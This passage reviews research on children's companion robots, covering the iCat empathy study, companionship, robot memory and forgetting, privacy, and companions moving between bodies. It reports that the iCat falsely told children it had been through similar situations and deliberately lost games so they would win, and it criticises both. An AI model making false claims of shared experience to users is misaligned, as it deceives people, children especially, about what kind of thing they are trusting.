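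Even if the ratings held steady, it isn't clear that empathy was the reason. All the children played with the empathic robot, so the only comparison is with different children in the 2009 study. The group kept the two designs as similar as possible, and the contrast is encouraging because ratings started high in both. But the newer robot also used children's names, recalled earlier games and commented on their progress. Any of these might have helped, with or without the software that read their feelings.

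The timing of the questionnaires may have helped too. The children started with an advantage in the first, third and fifth games, and the robot in the second and fourth. The children answered the questionnaires after two of the easier games, which made the comparison fair but left out their opinion of the robot after the harder games, when they probably needed support most.

The group's main caveat is *suggestibility*, children's tendency to give the answers they think adults want, which may be stronger at school. Two experimenters were in the room during each game, and a third interviewed the child afterwards. The group tried to reduce the problem by combining questionnaires with interviews, but a child who wants to please an adult can do so in both. They also planned to analyse the video recordings, which would have been a better check. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot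 How It Evolves over Time* (2024) studied 321 children of the same age who had a small robot at home. It used both self-reports and observation because earlier research had not shown clearly how the choice between them affects findings.

These ratings are also an imperfect measure of interest in the everyday sense, because the sessions were scheduled, as Pepper's were. An adult brought each child to the iCat, and the alternative was homework or another supervised after-school activity. The study therefore shows that children still spoke well of the robot after five games that had been arranged for them. An optional sixth game would have shown more directly whether they wanted to continue.

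Bickmore and Picard had already run a stronger test with Laura, an on-screen character that encouraged people to exercise. About 100 people were meant to use the system daily. After four weeks, people whose Laura used relationship-building behaviours, including empathy, rated their working relationship with it more highly and had a stronger desire to continue than people whose Laura lacked those behaviours. This makes it more plausible that empathy can help over several weeks. However, the study didn't isolate empathy from Laura's other social behaviours, and a robot's body may change the result.

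The 2014 study had only one condition because time and resources were limited. A follow-up could randomly assign children to the full empathic robot or to one that remembers names and past games but ignores their feelings. If ratings fell only with the second robot, the evidence for empathy as the explanation would be much stronger than it is now.

### Social presence and companionship over time

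Researchers who measure social presence often hope that it indicates something about the relationship. Sharan, Peter and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this idea in *Robots as social companions?*, surveying 400 children aged 8 to 9 in five waves. They started from the Media Are Social Actors theory, according to which social signals from a device lead people to respond to it socially. They treated perceived companionship as the signal and social presence as the response.

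In their first analysis, they tested whether a child's score on one measure predicted the other measure at the next wave, after allowing for earlier scores. Companionship predicted greater social presence about half of the time, but social presence generally didn't predict greater companionship. In their second analysis, they separated lasting differences between children from changes within the same child, and found no consistent relationship over time in either direction.

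The second analysis matters more for a companion robot. Some children may like everything about robots and give high ratings on both measures in every wave. This could make the measures appear to influence each other even if a change in one never leads to a change in the other. A designer needs to know whether increasing a child's sense of social presence will later make the robot a better companion for that child, and Sharan and colleagues found no reliable evidence that it will.

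Their study doesn't test the iCat's empathic model, and although it had 25 times as many children, it still measured only what they reported. But it makes it harder to infer the children's sense of companionship from the Parede results on social presence. Even if social presence had stayed perfectly stable for five weeks, their sense of companionship could still have risen or fallen.

### Whether the robot's concern is sincere

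Paiva's group ends the 2014 study by asking how far children believe the robot's support is sincere, and whether adults should tell them beforehand that its concern isn't real. The group also raises the ethical question of what happens if the robot suddenly breaks down, or fails to respond suitably in a situation that seems trivial.

The answer about sincerity depends on the kind of support. Chess software can judge whether a move is strong, so the iCat's praise for a good move can be accurate even though the robot feels no admiration. But in one of its emotional support lines, the iCat told children that it understood how they felt because it had been through similar situations, which was untrue. Since the children preferred esteem support, designers could probably remove such claims and keep most of what the children liked.

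The iCat's deliberate bad moves could mislead children about how well they play chess. At the end of a game, it might congratulate a child on having won three games out of four, and the score would be correct even if it had let the child win some of them. Many parents let children win, and a human teacher may too, but a teacher can decide when a particular child is ready to lose.

The argument for explaining the robot's concern to children is that their trust should not depend on a false belief, especially when every child in the study said they could count on the robot. At least one child was unsure what kind of thing the iCat was, and wanted to invite it to sleep over but then wondered whether a robot sleeps. The main argument against explaining is that it might spoil the experience without protecting anyone, because children can enjoy a story or a puppet while knowing that it isn't real.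 Researchers could test this by giving half the children the explanation before the first game. If both halves rated the robot's support equally, there would be little reason to withhold the explanation. If the informed children felt much less supported, the benefit would have depended on their misunderstanding, and the ethical objection to withholding the explanation would be stronger.

Failures of empathy may be more common than breakdowns, because the robot only estimates what a child feels. Cramer and colleagues showed people a four-minute video of an iCat playing a cooperative game with an actor. People trusted the robot less when its empathic responses didn't suit the situation than when they did. The experiment had no version without empathy, so it can't show whether unsuitable empathic responses are worse than none.

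A robot can also remain in a child's life after it has stopped working as intended. Zhao and McEwen reasoned that a robot's social role might long outlast its planned use, so for *The robot that stayed* they interviewed 19 families in 2025 who had taken in a reading robot for their preschool children in 2021. The Parede children's games, by contrast, ended after five weeks. The published results don't cover how the children felt about that. A short interview a month later could have tested what they meant when they said they could count on the iCat.

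## What a companion should remember, and whether it stays the same in a new body

Besides responding to children's feelings, the iCat remembered a little about each child. A robot can remember a person in two ways. A *user profile* holds facts that are currently true of someone, such as that Maria likes chess. An *episodic memory* holds particular past events, each with its time and place, such as that Maria laughed last Tuesday after trapping the robot's queen. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, computational models of memory tend to make a similar distinction between episodic memory and *semantic* memory, which holds general knowledge.

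The difference matters when a person changes. If Maria gives up chess for football, a robot with only a profile replaces chess with football. A robot with an episodic memory still remembers their games, so it can ask why she stopped or mention one that they both enjoyed. *The detection of episodic memory in others biases social choice* (Ciaramelli, Waisman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 50 and 125 people, which found that noticing episodic memory in another person affects social choices. A robot's recollections may not have the same effect.

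The iCat's memory was somewhere between a profile and an episodic memory. When Maria came back, it could greet her by name, tell her that six days had passed since their last game and that it had won, and ask whether she had been practising. It was referring to a particular game, but it used little more than the game's date and result.

Even this much recall can help a relationship, because it shows the child that the robot can tell her apart from the others and turns five separate games into a series with a running score. But it doesn't show that the robot noticed how she played. The robot logged every move, so it could have mentioned the knight move that saved her the week before. Such a remark would have been harder to program, but she would have been less likely to mistake it for something the robot tells everyone. The iCat did use past games to choose what support to offer, though a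 child would probably not have recognised that as remembering.

### Feeling an event again

Before LIREC, Paiva had worked on software characters with memories of their own lives. *Agents that remember can tell stories*, which she co-wrote with Ho, Dias and others, describes how such a character could reconstruct past events and how those events could influence its relationships. FAtiMA, the agent architecture, stored an emotional reaction with each event. But Gomes, Martinho and Paiva (2011) point out in *I've Been Here Before! Location and Appraisal in Memory Retrieval* that it retrieved these events only to summarise the character's life story, and that recall was not itself an emotional experience.

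Their own model, which LIREC helped to fund, follows the psychologist Endel Tulving's idea that people relive events when they remember them. A cue brings back a stored event, and the character *appraises* it again, judging how good or bad it was for itself and others. This judgement produces an emotion. To keep the model simple, the group used location as the only cue, so a character remembers an event when it comes near the place where the event happened.

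In their example, two game characters who are friends walk through a tunnel, and one falls into a trap and dies. The software rates how desirable the event is for the survivor and for the friend, from −10 to 10. Suppose the ratings are −4 and −8. The survivor's distress has a strength of 4, the size of the first rating, and its pity has a strength of 6, the average size of the two ratings, (4 + 8) / 2. The software then reduces each strength by a threshold that represents the character's resistance to that emotion.

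The software stores only events that cause an emotion, and records the place, time and emotion with each one. It keeps a new memory in a short-term store for the first 20 seconds, during which the character can't retrieve it. This prevents the character from reminiscing about the accident while it is still standing beside the trap.

Much later, the survivor passes within two metres of the trap. The software retrieves the event, appraises it again and multiplies the strengths by a fraction, because remembering is usually less intense than the original experience. With a fraction of one half and thresholds of 2, and leaving aside the character's mood, the invented ratings give these results:

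| | Distress | Pity |
|---|---|---|
| Strength when the friend falls | 4 | 6 |
| After subtracting the threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Strength on recall | 2 | 3 |
| After subtracting the threshold | 0 | 1 |

The survivor no longer feels distress, but some pity remains. It looks sad, and a thought balloon shows that a memory is the cause. The second appraisal uses the character's current goals, so a survivor that had stopped caring about its friend would remember the fall without pity.

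The fraction stays the same however often the character returns. In *Between Downward Spirals and Habituation*, Gomes, Paiva and Martinho (2011) modelled two ways the intensity of human recall changes. In a *downward spiral*, a depressed person keeps retrieving painful memories, which makes them more intense. In *habituation*, remembering an event in a setting that feels safe makes it less intense. In the tunnel, a downward spiral would raise the fraction with each visit, and habituation would lower it. The group presents both as features of human memory, but the designer of a companion would probably want only habituation, because a downward spiral would make a robot look sadder about an old quarrel each time it entered the kitchen.

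To test the first model, Gomes and colleagues showed 96 people the tunnel story on video. When the survivor returned, it looked sad, neutral or happy, the last representing a character that expressed emotions at random. Viewers rated the sad character above the neutral one for coherence, awareness, change with experience and how understandable its behaviour was, but it scored significantly higher than the happy one only for coherence. Some viewers called the happy character "mean" or "sadistic", apparently assuming that it remembered the death and was pleased about it, so a well-timed facial expression can suggest a memory that the character doesn't have.

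The viewers only watched a character remember its own friend, which is different from having a robot remember them. The location cue would also work badly for a robot like the iCat, which never leaves its table. Every game it has played happened there, so it would recall them all at once. It would need other cues, such as the child's face or a familiar position on the board.

### Forgetting by generalising

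Other LIREC partners made forgetting part of the design. Ho, Lim and colleagues (2009), in *An Initial Memory Model for Virtual and Robot Companions Supporting Migration*, proposed a short-term memory that helps a companion focus on its current goals, and a long-term memory that holds events in chronological order. The companion would remember events that mattered to it or its user, and generalise or restructure those that were ethically sensitive or had little long-term value. Ho, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling human memory in robotic companions for personalisation and long-term adaptation*, described a first working version, with semantic and episodic memory, in the Hertfordshire house.

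Lim, Aylett and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting Through Generalisation*, worked out one way to generalise. Their example companion talks to a user called Amy about fruit and asks whether she would like a banana. The software searches its record for combinations of details that occur at least four times. It starts with single details, such as who acted, and extends the frequent ones by one detail at a time until it has combinations of six. One of these six-detail combinations occurs five times, and from it the companion infers that talking to Amy is desirable.

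This method treats frequency as a sign of importance. If Amy mentions only once that bananas make her ill, the software will not generalise from the remark, even though this fact is more useful than knowing that she is pleasant to talk to. A companion that then gradually forgot the details would lose this fact. Emotional tags could preserve it, but only if the software identified it as important.

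Lim and colleagues also asked whether people want a companion that forgets. They had 64 people imagine living with a robot for six months, and most preferred a memory with humanlike forgetting to a permanent one, with or without a reset function. In a second study, 20 people watched videos of a virtual companion that remembered everything and one that remembered only significant events. Significantly more of them found the conversation with the selective companion natural. Slightly more liked the one that remembered everything, but this difference was not significant. Lim and colleagues conclude that people are hesitant about perfect memory. The second study only partly supports this, because someone can find forgetting natural and still want a companion that remembers every appointment.

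Forgetting at least seems better than remembering wrongly. For *Users's expectations of IVA recall and forgetting*, Bransky and Richards (2011) had people talk to a virtual estate agent in three online sessions. They found even a complete failure to recall something more believable and less frustrating than recalling it incorrectly.

This matters more now that companions can use language models. A language model can pick out people, places and times from ordinary conversation, which would spare designers much of the work of defining events by hand. But it can also fluently describe events that never happened. Designers would also still have to work out when a companion should bring up a memory. Campos, Kennedy and Lehman (2018), in *Challenges in Exploiting Conversational Memory in Human-Agent Interaction*, concluded that the way users contribute to conversations demands further adaptation,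 which is a significant challenge for designers.

### Five conversations with Hero

The best evidence that memory helps a relationship last comes from Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*. Forty-six Dutch schoolchildren, almost all aged 8 to 10, began a series of five 15-minute conversations with a robot called Hero over two months. The researchers paired children by age and gender, then randomly assigned one child in each pair to a robot with a memory and the other to one without.

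Both robots told a continuing story about training for the Robot Olympics, written with three professional writers. From the second session, the robot with a memory used it about once a minute. It called children by name, mentioned things they had told it, chose some topics to suit their interests and let their earlier decisions affect the story. It also greeted them with a secret handshake they had helped create. The other robot waved instead and made generic remarks of the same length.

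Children in both groups were very willing to continue at first. After the fifth session, median willingness was 4.8 out of 5 with the memory and 4.3 without it. It had fallen significantly from 4.6 in the group without the memory, but had not fallen significantly in the other group. The test of whether the groups changed differently narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence comes mainly from the last session. A study of three sessions would have found no benefit on this measure.

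The children felt less close to the robot in the fifth session than in the third in both groups, but closeness ended higher with the memory (3.95) than without it (3.41). Memory therefore seems to have slowed the decline in closeness rather than made the children feel closer over time. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the children may have rated an imagined friendship at first and their actual friendship with the robot later.

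Children didn't disclose more about themselves to the robot with a memory, but they were mostly prompted to explain choices such as a favourite pizza topping, which left little room for intimacy. They did smile more. When the robot referred to something personal, 36% smiled, compared with 6% of those who heard a generic remark. The secret handshake got smiles from 44% and the wave from 14%. However, a handshake with dance moves may be funnier than a wave even without any shared history, and only one person coded the videos.

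Hero had no software for reading children's feelings, but its memory kept them willing to continue. This makes it more plausible that the iCat's memory helped keep its ratings steady at Parede. It is unclear how much the children valued being remembered, because Hero's memory had eight uses, and choosing topics a child likes would improve a conversation even if the child never noticed why.

A robot's memory may also suit children of some ages better than others. Ligthart and colleagues describe an experiment by Leite, Pereira and Lehman in which children aged 7 to 10 showed more positive emotion when a robot used its memory, while those aged 4 to 6 showed more when it did not.

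### What a companion at home should forget

A companion that remembers events also collects information that nobody chose to give it. *Advocating an ethical memory model for artificial companions from a human-centred perspective* (Vargas, Fernaeus and colleagues, 2011) applies three major ethical theories to devices that record people on their own initiative and use the data in later interactions. In *We all need to forget, even robots*, Stanton imagines a household robot that sees someone smoke a cigarette after that person promised their spouse that they had quit.

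The LIREC memory designs could handle the cigarette badly. A memory that keeps emotional events would be especially likely to keep this one if the smoker looked guilty. Generalising would remove the details of each evening, but after four such evenings the companion might infer that the person smokes whenever the spouse is out, which reveals more than any single event.

Lim, Aylett and colleagues (2009), in *A Socially-Aware Memory for Companion Agents*, instead proposed "situational forgetting", in which the companion doesn't disclose sensitive information. This is closer to discretion than to forgetting. It could stop the robot from telling the spouse, but the manufacturer or an intruder might still be able to read the record. Deleting the record protects against all of them, but also removes anything useful in it. That matters little for a cigarette, but losing a record of missed doses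 of medicine could be serious. In that case, it may be better protection to keep the record and let the patient decide whether a doctor or relative can see it.

A companion can also avoid collecting sensitive information. Hero asked only about harmless subjects, such as favourite animals and food. Its microphone was on only while a child answered, for about three seconds on average, and the researchers entered names by hand so the robot wouldn't send them to Google's speech recognition service. Hero's benefits therefore didn't depend on knowing anything very private. A robot that helps someone wash or take medicine can't be so selective, but it can still delete what it no longer needs. Letting the owner erase its memory also helps, but it doesn't protect visitors, who may not know what the robot has recorded.

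### Changing bodies

A robot can't follow its owner onto a bus, but its "mind" can migrate to a phone. Wallace, Kriegel and Aylett argue in *Migrating Artificial Companions* that access to different bodies can provide more constant companionship. Migration also means that a companion could take its memories of what it saw at home into the office.

The software alone doesn't settle whether a companion in a new body is still the same companion. A computer can copy a program and its memories exactly, so two robots could run the same "mind" at once and have an equal claim to be the original. The Hertfordshire researchers avoided this problem by letting their companion occupy only one body at a time. The LIREC experiments mostly studied what leads people to believe they are still dealing with the same companion.

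Keeping its memory might make a companion seem the same in a new body. Aylett, Kriegel and colleagues (2013), in *Do i remember you?*, tested this with a treasure hunt in which a character moved from a screen to a phone and accompanied the player. They assigned 15 people to each of three conditions, which varied whether the character's memory of the interaction moved with it. Memory affected how competent people thought the character was, but had no significant effect on whether they strongly perceived it as the same one. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result makes sense, because people are used to devices sharing data, such as a phone and a laptop showing the same messages, without seeing them as one character.

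Paiva's group studied migration with its Pleo pet, which had a robot body called PhyPleo and an on-screen one called ViPleo. GAIPS lists four papers on it from 2010 to 2014, which cover long-term attachment, the design of the two bodies and people's reactions to migration. Unlike an assistant, a pet has no appointments to remember, so keeping its identity would mean carrying over its condition and temperament instead. For example, a child who has just fed the on-screen dinosaur would find it odd if the robot were still hungry.

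When an assistant changes bodies, continuing its tasks may matter most to whether people see it as the same companion. In *Prototyping Realistic Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction for the Study of Agent Migration*, Koay, Syrdal and Dautenhahn had nine people visit the Hertfordshire house twice a week for five weeks and interact with a companion that changed bodies. The participants became more certain of its identity over time, and the most important reason was that it continued its tasks from one body to the next. They also found the signals that it was migrating clearer in later sessions. Some of their certainty may have come from the study's continuing story, which was about a single companion.

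LIREC probably helped fund this study. *Sharing spaces, sharing lives*, by Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, describes what seems to be the same study or a closely related one, with eight participants in the same house, and credits both LIREC and another European project, ACCOMPANY. The companion moved between two similar robots, only one of which could drive around. When asked to compare the two directly, participants felt closer to the mobile robot, and they also rated it as more likeable. The difference was not significant on a separate scale of closeness.

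Some participants described exchanging instructions with the stationary robot but sharing an experience with the one that followed them around, though they admitted that its following had no practical benefit. A person could feel closer to one body than to the other and still think of both as the same companion, just as people can feel closer to a friend in person than over the phone.
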